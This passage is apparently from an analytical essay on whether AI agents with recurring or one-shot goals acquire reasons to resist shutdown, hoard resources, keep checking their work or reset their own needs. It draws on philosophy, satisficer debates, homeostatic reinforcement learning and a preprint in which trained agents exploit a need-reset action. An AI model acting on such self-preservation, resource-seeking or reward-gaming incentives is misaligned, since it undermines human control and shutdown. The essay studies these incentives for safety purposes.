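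Aquinas assumed less about supply than Aristotle did. When Aquinas said that bodily goods run out, he meant that a person who has eaten a meal no longer has it. He did not discuss whether the next meal will arrive, or how death affects the desire for food. Hobbes could have accepted Aquinas's whole argument about succession and still asked how the agent would get its later meals.

#### Epicurean confidence

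Epicurus gave more weight to future supply. In Saint-Andre's translation of the *Vatican Sayings*, anyone who is free of hunger, thirst and cold, "and who is confident of continuing to have these things", rivals the gods for happiness. A person who has eaten today but dreads next month is therefore not yet satisfied. The condition is weaker in the translation on Epicurism.info, where the person only "expects" to remain free of these pains.

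A ration agent that eats on 999 days out of 1,000 can reasonably expect to eat tomorrow, but its chance of eating every day for ten years is 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 2.6 per cent. If confidence means near certainty about the whole future, the agent needs a better supply, and an even better one if it plans for a century.

Epicurus wrote in *Principal Doctrines* that people who secretly break the social agreement can never be sure of escaping discovery, even if they have already escaped ten thousand times, because they might still be caught before they die. A similar argument would seem to apply to food, since someone who has always had enough might still run short. He could treat the cases differently because he thought a shortage of food would do little harm. He taught that extreme pain is brief, lasting pain is mild, and death is nothing to the person who dies. Wrongdoers, by contrast, live in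 terror of a punishment they expect to be dreadful.

A change of belief therefore does much to limit what people seek, by reducing how much security they need. It doesn't remove hunger, since Epicurus counted a desire as unnecessary only if leaving it unmet causes no pain. But someone who learns to enjoy plain food needs a smaller and cheaper store than someone who requires a feast. Epicurus wrote in *Letter to a Friend* that he valued independence of circumstance because it lets people who have few possessions be content with them.

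But belief isn't enough by itself. Epicurus called any means of gaining security from other people a natural good, and he thought a quiet private life became possible once a person had "tolerable security", with enough power for support and some material prosperity. This amounts to a modest reserve and modest control. But according to the *Vatican Sayings*, a free person can't easily acquire great wealth without serving crowds or rulers, and someone who happens to come by it can share it with neighbours to win their goodwill.

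Sharing a store of goods wins friends, and Epicurus considered friendship the most important thing that wisdom provides for a happy life. According to the *Vatican Sayings*, trusting that friends will help benefits us more than the help itself. Epicurus thought it wrong to seek constant benefits from friends, but also that someone who never connects friendship with help cuts off all hope for the future. His ideal of *autarkeia* is often translated as "self-sufficiency", but Saint-Andre prefers "self-reliance" because an Epicurean sage needs friends and so is not entirely self-sufficient.

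This arrangement can fail when friends suffer the same misfortune. Suppose the ration agent has ten friends who would give it food, but they all depend on the same river for their crops. If the river dries up, none of them will have anything to spare. The agent is safer if some of them live elsewhere, just as a second delivery helped it more because it failed independently of the first. Neither the friends nor the store can remove the remaining risk, so an Epicurean who accepts it must do so because of beliefs about pain and death.

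These beliefs have no obvious counterpart in a ration agent that adds up its meals. The agent doesn't dread hunger, so nobody can calm it by explaining that hunger is bearable. If its score counts every future ration equally, a longer supply is better by its own standard, so it isn't mistaken to want one. Epicurus added that someone who understands the limits of life no longer needs things that take "labor and conflict" to win. The ration agent would give up such things only where, as with the fences, more safety took more food than it saved.

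## The view that only goals finished once are safe

Aristotle and Epicurus tried to show that an agent can have a recurring need without seeking ever more. A machine's designer could avoid the problem by giving the machine a goal that it finishes once. This suggests the view that only such one-shot goals are safe. After an agent achieves one, survival and resources are of no further use to it, whereas a recurring need or a maintenance goal keeps both useful for as long as it lasts.

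An agent that has to fetch one cup of coffee gains less from preventing its own shutdown than an agent that has to keep the cup full for a year. Both can work only while they are running. Suppose each minute carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone switches the agent off. Fetching a cup takes ten minutes, so a perfect defence against shutdown would raise the first agent's chance of success by about 0.0001. Without a defence, the second agent would run for an average of only about 69 days of the year, so the same defence would multiply its expected score by more than five. Once the coffee has arrived, the first agent gains nothing by staying on, while the second still needs to run for the rest of the year.

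But these numbers depend on how long the job takes, and a one-shot goal can take a long time and a great deal of material. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, recall a speculation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that an AI trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search for a proof, even though it would need to find the proof only once. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a goal that an AI can fully satisfy may still be hard to satisfy. An AI that wanted only a few solar systems' worth of resources would start with the Earth's, and could leave it uninhabitable. So the view is plausible only for one-shot goals that also need little time and material.

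### What proposals for limited AI imply

The proposals closest to this view call only for goals with limits. The claim that only one-shot goals are safe follows if one also treats any goal that is never finished for good as unlimited.

Arbital, an online reference work, covers AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Its *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a limited part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task, because more effort always produces more paperclips. Its *Limited AGI* extends these limits to the AI's internal workings, so that every part of the system tries to do only a limited amount.

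*Task AGI*, a related page, suggests that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might be easier to make safe if it carried out a series of limited orders instead of pursuing long-term goals on its own. It could ask its users what they meant, and it would need only enough power for the current task. People might also find it easier to explain what counts as curing cancer without killing patients than to describe everything they value. The expected gain is modest, with the problem going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

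The engineer Eric Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he observed that present AI systems do roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". *AI Services (CAIS)*, a short summary of his proposal, contrasts such services with agents that pursue open-ended goals over an unbounded period. By this distinction, an agent that has to eat every day forever belongs with the open-ended agents, however small its meals are.

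In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz presents limited AI as a fallback for a world in which people seem unlikely either to slow AI down or to learn how to make arbitrarily powerful systems safe. His argument requires only that limits make the problem more manageable, not that every ongoing goal is dangerous.

The strongest argument for the view is about preparation. *The advantage of not being open-ended*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, considers how long to spend speeding up a program before running it on a list of numbers. Ten minutes of improvement is worthwhile if the list has millions of large numbers and would take hours, but not if it has five small numbers and would take seconds. The programmer can judge from the list when to stop preparing. The essay argues that if someone tells a capable AI to improve a chess program as much as it can, nothing stops the AI from first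 improving, as much as possible, its own ability to improve programs.

A need that recurs without end can make a large investment worthwhile even if the agent's supply is perfectly secure. Suppose the ration agent can spend *n* minutes building a tool that saves it one minute every day. If the agent lives forever and doesn't discount, the tool eventually repays any *n*, even a million. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the savings are worth 100 minutes today, so the agent won't spend longer than that. An agent that eats only once would gain at most one minute.

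### An agent that is never certain

The main objection to the view is that a one-time goal can also give an agent reason to keep acting after the goal is met. An early example is Bostrom's agent that wants 32 paperclips and keeps rechecking them. His *Superintelligence* (2014) uses a target of one million paperclips and explains that the agent would keep checking because a reasonable agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed.

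Yudkowsky and Soares's agent with the red car is in a similar position, because it can keep making sure that the car is red. But their example combines two reasons for continuing: defending the car's color and doubting whether the goal was met. An agent with the maintenance goal of keeping the car red has something to defend. An agent that only has to paint the car red once can stop defending it when the paint is dry, but it may still doubt whether it painted the right car.

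Arbital illustrates the problem with the sorcerer's apprentice in the Disney film, who orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded workshop. Imagine that the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. The cauldron occupies a small space, the job has a time limit, and no result is better than 1. But the broomstick's camera may be faulty or its memory corrupt, so its probability of success is never exactly 1, and another bucket of water would raise it slightly. There can then be an endless series of plans π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each of which takes more effort than the one before and has a higher expected score:

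E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

The benefit of repeated checking shrinks quickly. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that it has delivered its parcel, and each check, with any correction that follows, removes nine tenths of its remaining doubt. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.009, the second by 0.0009 and the third by 0.00009. However many checks it makes, they add less than 0.01 in total. An agent with anything else to do would soon stop, but one whose only goal was to deliver the parcel could keep checking for these tiny gains because it has no other use for its time.

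This gives recurring needs an unexpected advantage. Suppose an agent has 100 rations, and each check uses up one ration's worth of energy. If it only ever needs one meal, it will use the other 99 rations to check that it really ate a full meal. If it needs a meal every day and no more deliveries are coming, it won't check at all, because each check would sacrifice a whole future meal in return for at most 0.009 of today's. The advantage disappears once the agent has so much that checking no longer puts any later meal at risk.

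### Settling for good enough

An obvious reply is to let the agent stop when it is sure enough. Arbital proposes a broomstick that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. Once it has carried out such a plan, it has no reason to keep looking for more elaborate ones. Arbital says that this rule appears to make filling the cauldron a genuine task, "so far as we know".

But the rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan the broomstick chooses. Flooding the whole workshop also fills the cauldron with a probability above 0.95, and so would a plan that fills it and then destroys the world after 1 pm. The broomstick has no reason to prefer these plans or to avoid them. Arbital therefore treats the rule as a starting point. Designers would also have to penalize large side effects or make the agent optimize only mildly. They would have to check the agent's parts too, since a subprocess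 that tried to use memory as efficiently as possible would still have an open-ended goal.

#### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer might remove its own stopping rule. A satisficer is content with any action whose expected score reaches a target, while a maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected score. In Armstrong's example, a satisficer scores one point per paperclip and has a target of 9. Once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected score is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it doesn't try to make more or obsessively count the ones it has.

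But before it reaches its target it has to choose a way of getting there. Armstrong argued that, if *U* is the number of paperclips, then in general

E[U, given an agent that maximises U] ≥ E[U, given an agent that satisfices U].

A satisficer can expect to do at least as well by becoming a maximiser, because a maximiser always makes the best available decision and a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. This doesn't hold if others punish agents for being maximisers. A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its target could therefore turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out the plan, which may be easier for an agent that can rewrite itself. Armstrong concluded that, without very well designed rules against such changes, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

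The title of his post claims more than the inequality proves. A satisficer doesn't care how far it exceeds its target, so if it can already reach 9, it has no reason to become a maximiser just because a maximiser would do better. One commenter raised this objection, and Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer might not meet the target. If it did, the agent would be content to stay as it was and never get anything done. His reply shows that the agent has to do something and that it may become a maximiser. Whether it does depends on which acceptable plan it finds first.

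Another commenter, BruceyB, described a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses them, he offers her 10. Before the toss, Sally knows that she would accept the 9 because they meet her target, so her expected score is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which falls short. A maximiser would hold out for 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets Sally's target.

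The example depends on Sally judging each decision separately. If she could commit to a complete strategy before the show, she would decide to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong concluded from this that such an agent would behave like a maximiser anyway in many situations. But another commenter pointed out that it could still choose between strategies whenever more than one reached the target. With a target of 8.5, Sally could go on the show as she is and take the 9.

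#### Where to put the limit

Other critics thought Armstrong had put the limit in the wrong place. His satisficer limits the expected number of paperclips, so its score is in effect min(E[paperclips], 9). It would be content with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is 10, even though it would almost certainly end up with none. If the limit applies to the actual number of paperclips, the score is E[min(paperclips, 9)]. The gamble is then almost worthless, so the agent prefers to make nine paperclips, and a tenth is useful only if one of the nine might be missing.

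Armstrong answered that this second agent is simply a maximiser with a limited score, and he agreed with one critic that they were only arguing about words. But where the limit is placed matters for safety. An agent with a limit on paperclips keeps counting, because its expected score can always come a little closer to 9. An agent with a limit on the expected number can stop, but it will accept reckless ways of reaching the target. The ration agent's score, min(*x*, 1), limits the rations themselves, so that agent keeps counting each day.

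Armstrong also tried to design a satisficer that would stay above its target in future, which is close to a maintenance goal. He noted that an agent that must never let its expected score fall below 9 can blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reaches 9, so that no further information can lower its estimate. Similarly, a ration agent that had to remain 95 per cent sure of its next meal could meet the requirement by never looking in the cellar. A requirement that applies to the agent's confidence and not to the food can therefore lead the agent to give up its supplies, or even its existence.

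### Effort and deadlines

A penalty for effort gives the agent a reason to stop, whereas a target only allows it to stop. If the penalty for each check of the parcel is 0.0005 of the agent's score, the agent makes two checks and stops, because a third would add only 0.00009. If the penalty is a tenth as large, it makes three. The number of checks therefore rises slowly as checking gets easier, but it has no upper limit if the penalty can fall to zero.

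Some people expect the cost to become very small for an extremely capable AI. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who predicts low costs is making an assumption about the agent's desires. This is a fair reply to a claim about unknown agents, but it also implies that designers would have to make the agent dislike effort and specify what counts as effort.

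Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model shows that the way a one-shot goal is specified matters. Their agent has such a goal, since it takes a finite sequence of actions and then halts, and its score depends only on the final state of the universe. They define a "cheap lunch" as a way of gathering resources that uses some supplies but causes no permanent loss, such as building solar panels, which later return the energy used to make them. An agent with spare supplies never lowers its score by taking a cheap lunch in a region it doesn't care about. A penalty on the net energy it has used by the end would not deter it from building the panels. A penalty on all the work done along the way might, if it also covers work by any machine the agent builds.

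A deadline works differently by removing the value of anything done after a certain time. The broomstick's deadline of 1 pm does not prevent the flood, because the broomstick can pour water as fast as possible until then. But no later bucket can change how full the cauldron was at 1 pm, so the broomstick then has no reason to keep pouring or checking. Bostrom's agent with a million paperclips has no deadline, so if it finds in a hundred years that one is missing, replacing it still serves its goal. An agent with a deadline may have a little doubt about whether the time has passed, since its clock might be fast, but that doubt disappears as the hours pass.

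Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. He argues that it would be irrational for the AI to enhance its own intelligence or hoard resources, because that would only delay the milk. This is right about the time before the delivery. But once the milk seems to have arrived, the AI has no delay left to avoid, and it might keep checking that it brought milk and not cream. If it instead had a ten-minute deadline, checking could not help after the deadline passed.

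Designers can combine these rules. An agent might have to deliver a parcel by noon, accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success, and choose the one that takes the least total effort, including its helpers' effort. That agent would probably deliver the parcel and stop. Its safety would then come from the rules about time, confidence and effort, not from having only one parcel to deliver.

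### A recurring need as a series of tasks

The main objection to the view that only one-shot goals are safe is that the same rules can apply to a single occasion of a recurring need. Suppose a person orders a machine each morning to bring one ration by noon, with a fresh limit on its effort. On Monday the machine's score depends only on Monday's ration. When noon passes, it has no reason to guard the field, stock the cellar or resist someone who switches it off. On Tuesday it gets a new order. It may bring 36,500 rations in a century, as many as the ration agent eats, without ever having a reason to provide for the next day.

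*Task AGI* already allows for this, since its system carries out a series of orders, each with its own end. The person gets hungry every day, but the machine's goal does not have to extend beyond the current meal. The order "keep the cup full" can be replaced by "bring a cup within ten minutes," given each time someone finds the cup empty. The person may get slightly worse service, because a machine whose goal covers only the current cup will not buy more beans in advance unless someone orders it to.

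The arrangement also leaves people with part of the problem. Someone has to issue the orders and make sure enough food will be available, and *Task AGI* warns that users of such a system face a continuing temptation to misuse it. A person who depends on the machine may have Hobbes's reasons for securing the supply, and could order the machine to accumulate on their behalf.

Recurrence alone therefore doesn't separate safe goals from dangerous ones. The parcel agent without a deadline may go on checking forever, while the machine that brings a daily ration can be indifferent to everything after noon. If its designers instead scored the machine on the total rations it delivered over its lifetime, it would have a reason on Monday to make sure that Tuesday's order came.

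## What exactly the agent wants: six forms a recurring need can take

A machine can be scored on one day's ration or on the lifetime total, and the same choice arises for what the ration agent itself wants. "It wants one ration a day" could describe at least six different scores, which differ in whether they give the agent a reason to try to stay in existence and whether they give it a reason to store food.

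To compare the six forms, suppose one ration fully meets the agent's need for a day. If the agent eats *x*ₜ rations on day *t*, then min(*x*ₜ, 1) is how fully it meets its need that day. Missing a meal leaves the agent hungry but doesn't destroy it. Unless stated otherwise, the discount factor is γ = 0.999 a day, which halves the weight of a ration about every 693 days. Once the agent stops running, it gains and loses nothing more.

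### A present appetite

The simplest score is min(*x*₀, 1), which counts only today's ration. The agent has a reason to keep running until it has eaten today. After that, like the machine that gets a new order each morning, it is indifferent to being shut down and to whether its cellar is full. If today's delivery were half a ration short, it would give up its field forever to get the missing half.

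An agent with a present appetite gives no weight on Monday to the hunger it will feel on Tuesday, so it doesn't prepare. The appetite can therefore return forever without leading the agent to accumulate anything, although the agent may often go hungry.

### A reward for every meal

Now suppose the agent gets 1 for each day on which it eats a full ration, and adds up all those rewards with discounting. This is a per-occasion reward. If the supply never fails, the total is

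S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying both sides by γ gives γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting leaves S − γS = 1, so S = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.999, an endless supply of daily rations is worth 1,000 to the agent.

Today's meal contributes 1 of that 1,000. If someone switches the agent off tonight, it loses the other 999, so it has a strong reason to prevent this. That reason doesn't weaken as the agent ages. Today, the meals after the tenth year are worth only about 26, but when the agent gets there, its future will be worth 1,000 again. So although discounting caps the total, the agent never gets closer to having had enough.

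The agent also has a reason to protect its supply. Suppose that each night there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it loses its field for good. The value of its future falls from 1,000 to

1/(1 − 0.999 × 0.999) ≈ 500.

If it could remove this risk by going without food for a while, it would accept a fast of up to 692 days, because 1,000 × 0.999⁶⁹² is still slightly more than 500. So an agent that wants only one ration a day would go hungry for almost two years to secure later rations. For the same reason, it would store food in case deliveries failed, as long as the expected benefit of a stored ration outweighed the burden of storing it.

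### A reward for relief

Hunger's return is also bad for the agent, which a per-occasion reward leaves out. A net-relief reward includes it by adding reward when the agent's need falls and subtracting reward when the need rises.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that animals learn from a reward of this kind. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as its temperature and blood sugar near a preferred level, the set point. They defined an animal's drive *D* as the distance between its internal state and the set point, and the reward at each step as the fall in drive:

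*r*ₜ = *D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁.

Without discounting, the rewards over three steps add up to

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + (*D*₂ − *D*₃) = *D*₀ − *D*₃.

Every intermediate level is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the sum telescopes to *D*₀ − *D*_T after *T* steps. A drive can't be negative, so the total can never exceed the starting need *D*₀, however long the agent lives or however often it eats.

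Discounting doesn't raise this limit. Collecting the terms for each level of drive gives

*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²*D*_T₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹*D*_T.

Everything subtracted is zero or more, so the total is still at most *D*₀. To maximize the total, the agent should keep its drive low. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with discounting, maximizing reward is equivalent to minimizing discounted deviations from the set point. Without discounting, this no longer holds. They compared the undiscounted case to a hill walk on which each step down gains as much as the same step up loses, so only the heights of the start and the finish matter. An animal that starved for a year and then ate would get the same total as one that ate every day.

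#### What relief is worth over a lifetime

To apply this to the ration agent, suppose that it wakes with a need of 1, eats at noon and is hungry again at midnight. It gains 1 at noon and loses 1 at midnight. If δ is the discount factor for half a day, about 0.9995, then an endless life with a meal every day is worth

1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + … = 1/(1 + δ) ≈ 0.5.

The same life is worth 1,000 under the per-occasion reward. Under the other score, an agent that eats once and stops running that afternoon gets 1, the maximum, because it has collected the relief and avoided every later penalty. So the agent has a reason to keep running until its first meal and then a reason to stop.

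The result depends on what happens to the need when the agent stops. If the midnight charge still applies and nobody ever feeds the agent again, eating once and stopping is worth only 1 − δ, or 0.0005, so the agent would rather go on. Keramati and Gutkin's proof doesn't cover this case, because it compares only paths that end at the set point, and a starving animal's path does not.

The relief reward also gives an agent much less reason to store food than the per-occasion reward does. Under the relief reward, each meal earns 1 at noon and loses δ at midnight, so the agent loses only 0.0005 by missing one, compared with 1 under the per-occasion reward. If putting a ration in the cellar took effort worth 0.01, an agent rewarded per meal would do it for any meal it would probably miss otherwise, but an agent rewarded for relief would not.

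The agent may still prepare for a need it can foresee. Keramati and Gutkin discussed a 1980 experiment in which researchers gave rats a distinctive signal each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, which suggests that their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with the net-relief reward learned the same response, because warming up early kept its total deviation smaller.

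Net relief also makes excess unattractive in a way that min(*x*, 1) does not. According to the review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), eating at or beyond the set point raises the drive and so has a negative reward. Eating a second ration on the same day would therefore make the agent worse off. But this applies only to food the agent eats, because a ration in the cellar doesn't change its internal state.

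To explain why animals overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin added a constant bonus *T* to the reward for each portion. They showed that when the drive is the square of the deviation from the set point, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by *T*/2*K*, where *K* is the portion's nutritional content, so the animal settles at a higher level than its body needs.

The bonus also doesn't cancel, because the agent gets it by eating and doesn't lose it when hunger returns. If the ration agent gets a bonus of 0.01 for the taste of each meal, an endless series of meals is worth about 10 in bonuses alone, ten times the most that relief could bring. The agent then prefers an endless life to stopping after lunch, even though taste counts for only a hundredth as much as hunger on any one occasion.

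### A cost for each hungry day

We can also write the want as a penalty. The agent loses 1 point for each day that it is running and doesn't eat, and gains nothing for eating. An agent that eats every day gets the best possible score, 0, but so does an agent that isn't running.

If the delivery fails one day in ten, the agent's expected score for continuing to live is −0.1 a day, or −100 in total with γ = 0.999, so it would do better to stop at once. Stopping would be slightly better even if the delivery failed only one day in a million. Only an agent whose supply never fails is indifferent, and even it prefers to stop if the penalty also covers the hours between waking and eating.

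A reward for meals and a penalty for missed meals rank lives of equal length the same way, because the second score is the first minus 1 a day. The difference matters only if the agent can affect how long it lives. Suppose its score each day is min(*x*, 1) − *c*, where *c* is a fixed deduction for running. With *c* = 0 this is the per-occasion reward, and with *c* = 1 it is the penalty for each hungry day. In between, living on is worthwhile if the agent's chance of eating is greater than *c*. With a 0.9 chance of eating, it wants to live if *c* is 0.8 and to stop if *c* is 0.95.

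*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contains a general version of this result, for an idealized agent that knows the probabilities governing its environment. Death is equivalent to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. It is therefore the worst possible outcome if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they all lie between −1 and 0. The paper proposes using the negative range as a tripwire that would make an agent terminate itself once it became intelligent enough to threaten human safety.

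If the agent cannot stop itself, however, a penalty for each hungry day gives it the same reason to store food that a reward for each meal would, since missing a meal leaves it worse off by 1 in both cases. Stopping would be the best way to avoid hunger, and storing food is the best option left.

#### Wants that depend on being alive

Most people's hunger fits neither sign. They want to eat while they are alive, but they don't live for the sake of their next thousand meals or wish to die because they might miss one. In "The Makropulos Case", the philosopher Bernard Williams called a desire conditional if a person has it on the assumption that they will go on living, as with ordinary desires for food, clothes and shelter. A categorical desire, such as the wish to finish a book or see one's children grow up, gives a person a reason to go on living.

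Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman, EM, whose father gave her an elixir of life when she was 42. At 342 she has become bored, cold and indifferent, so she refuses to take it again and dies. Williams argued that any endless human life would turn out badly. If EM's character stays the same, everything that could happen to her and make sense to her has already happened. If it changes, it isn't clear why she should now look forward to the life of the person she will become. Presumably EM still got hungry every day, but her hunger gave her no reason to take the elixir.

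In *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła* (2016), a Polish translation of a 1994 essay, Fischer replied that Williams overlooked repeatable pleasures, such as good food, music and sex. These can satisfy a person completely at the time and still leave them wanting more later. Other pleasures exhaust themselves, as when a person who is afraid of heights climbs Mount Whitney to prove that they can, feels deeply satisfied, and never wants to climb a mountain again.

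Fischer gives the example of André, whose favourite dish is goose liver. When André found it superbly cooked in a small Swiss town, he stayed three more days and ordered it every evening. Fischer accepted that even the best food would become tiresome at every meal, but he saw no reason why all such pleasures should wear out if they were mixed and sensibly spaced. He thought they could support categorical desires even in an endless life. He also objected that Williams seemed to expect such a life to be absorbing all the time, which nobody expects of an ordinary life.

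Fischer's argument is about whether an endless life can be attractive to creatures like us, so it doesn't establish how much food an immortal André would hoard. It does show that the same meal can satisfy two different wants. A person who eats to stop being hungry needs some other reason to want another century, while André may want another century partly because it has dinners in it. An agent modeled with a per-occasion reward is always like André. Fischer adds that negative categorical desires can give a person a reason to stop living, and the penalty for each hungry day has the same effect.

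A purely conditional want is harder to write as a score. One could give the agent, when it stops, the score it could have expected by going on. With a 0.9 chance of eating each day, that would be 900. This score would have to change with the chance of eating. If it stayed at 900 when the chance rose to 0.99, the agent would want to live, and if the chance fell, it would want to stop.

Even then, the agent could have a reason to store food. Someone who doesn't much care whether they reach ninety may still save in case they do. Similarly, an agent with a conditional want can have no reason to prolong its life but still have a reason to provide for however long it lives.

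### A need that must never go unmet

Suppose instead that the agent cares only about whether it eats on every one of the next 3,650 days. It scores 1 if it does and 0 if it misses even one day. This want is much more demanding than one that rewards each meal, although the daily ration is the same.

| Chance that the ration arrives each day | Expected number of meals in ten years | Chance of eating every day for ten years |
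|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3,646.4 | 2.6% |
| 0.9999 | 3,649.6 | 69.4% |
| 0.99999 | 3,649.96 | 96.4% |

Raising the reliability of delivery from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds about three meals to the expected total, an increase of less than a tenth of one per cent. An agent that adds up meals without discounting would have little reason to build anything for that gain. For an agent with the single condition, the same improvement raises the score from 0.026 to 0.694, so it would give up far more to get it and would store food against failures that the other agent could ignore. If the condition covers an endless life, any constant risk brings the chance of success to zero, as it did with the fences.

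Whether this agent has a reason to keep existing depends on how the designer words the condition. If a day without running counts as a missed day, the agent has to survive all ten years. If the condition is only that it never goes hungry while running, it can guarantee success by eating today and then shutting down.

The single condition is also a strange model of hunger. An agent that misses a meal on day 12 has no reason to eat on day 13, because nothing it does later can change its score, whereas a real animal that misses a meal wants the next one more.

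### A ceiling on the whole life

The last form gives the agent a score that depends on its lifetime total of rations *N* but never passes a fixed limit. (Some proposals for AI systems apply the same idea to lifetime wealth.) For example, let the score be

1 − 2^(−*N*/1,000).

The agent reaches 0.5 after 1,000 rations, 0.75 after 2,000 and 0.875 after 3,000. After 10,000 rations, or about 27 years, all further rations together would add less than 0.001. Each meal the agent eats makes later ones matter less, whereas under discounting its future is worth as much in its twenty-eighth year as in its first.

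The ceiling also makes the agent cautious. If it is offered 1,000 rations for certain or an even chance of 3,000 or none, it takes the certain 1,000, because they score 0.5 and the gamble has an expected score of about 0.44. An agent that wanted as many rations as possible would take the gamble, because it yields 1,500 on average.

Such an agent still has some reason to go on living, because one more ration always adds something. If the score stopped rising at 10,000 rations, the want would become a one-shot goal that takes 27 years to finish. After that, the agent's only reason to survive would be doubt about whether it had counted correctly.

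Storing food helps this agent only if it might run out of time or if a gap in its supply might be permanent. If it is sure of living and eating forever, it can miss meals, or even eat only once a week, and be no worse off, because its total will still grow without limit and its score will still approach 1.

#### A cube on a desk

A proposal for AI systems applies a finite total to a maintenance goal. It comes from a commenter's reply to Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, which argues that developers should consider satisfying an AI's unintended wants if doing so is cheap, because refusing can turn a cooperative AI into an adversary. The commenter asked why such a want should be a short-sighted desire for reward. An AI could instead care about how long a tungsten cube stays on a particular person's desk, with later years counting for less:

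U = ∫₀^∞ e^(−0.231*t*) · [cube on the desk at time *t*] d*t*,

where *t* is in years and the bracket is 1 while the cube is there and 0 otherwise. The rate of 0.231 is ln 2 divided by 3, so half the total comes from the first three years, the period in which the commenter expected people to be using the system. The other half comes from the rest of history. If nobody ever moves the cube, the total is 1/0.231, or about 4.3.

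The commenter thought people could satisfy this want without affecting the AI's training or work, and that it would be fairly clear how well any given future satisfied it. The main drawback was that AIs would probably crave reward anyway, and strengthening that craving would be easier than adding a new one. The commenter guessed that this drawback was decisive.

The finite total doesn't by itself make the AI safe. Multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best, so an agent that wanted only the cube would act the same way whether the maximum was 4.3 or 4.3 billion. Like the ration agent that already has a 0.999 chance of eating, it would still take any extra safety it could get without giving anything up, and would refuse only steps that risked more than they could add.

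### The six forms compared

The table assumes that the delivery can fail and that γ = 0.999 where discounting applies. If the delivery could never fail, the agent would have no reason to store anything under any of the six scores.

| Form of the want | Score if it eats every day | Reason to go on existing | Reason to build a reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present appetite | 1 | Only until today's meal | None |
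| Per-occasion reward, summed | 1,000 | Strong, and never weakens | Yes, each missed meal costs 1 |
| Net-relief reward | About 0.5, never above 1 | Until the first meal, and longer only if the need still counts after it stops | Slight, each missed meal costs 0.0005 |
| Cost for each hungry day while running | 0 | None, and a reason to stop if it expects any hunger | Only if it can't stop |
| Need never unmet | 1 | Strong if a day without running counts as a miss, otherwise none after a meal | Very strong, until the first missed meal |
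| Bounded function of the lifetime total | Approaches 1 | Always some, but less with every meal | Only against permanent loss or lack of time |

Each row also assumes that the agent cannot change its own hunger. If it could switch hunger off, an agent penalized for each hungry day would do so and never need food again. Under the net-relief reward, switching hunger off would give the same reward as a meal. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each meal would gain nothing by switching hunger off, and might have a reason to stay hungry if it could eat only when hungry.

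### What a learning agent does with a bounded reward

These results describe an agent that always chooses the plan that maximizes its score, which a trained system may not do. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), a preprint, tested whether the ceiling on a net-relief reward keeps an agent that can reset its own needs from exploiting the reward.

In the main task, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, in a small grid where it can see only the area near it. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, with more for getting there sooner. Metoyer added three needs, which grow at every step. Seeing something new relieves one, picking up an object relieves another, and opening or closing a door relieves the third. Each need starts at 0.5, so the drive, which is the sum of their squares, starts at 0.75. By the telescoping argument, no agent can collect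 more than 0.75 from relief, so an agent that never reaches the goal can't score more than 0.75.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero. The best plan Metoyer found was to use this action once or twice and still go to the goal, which scored at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts. But agents trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the extra action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

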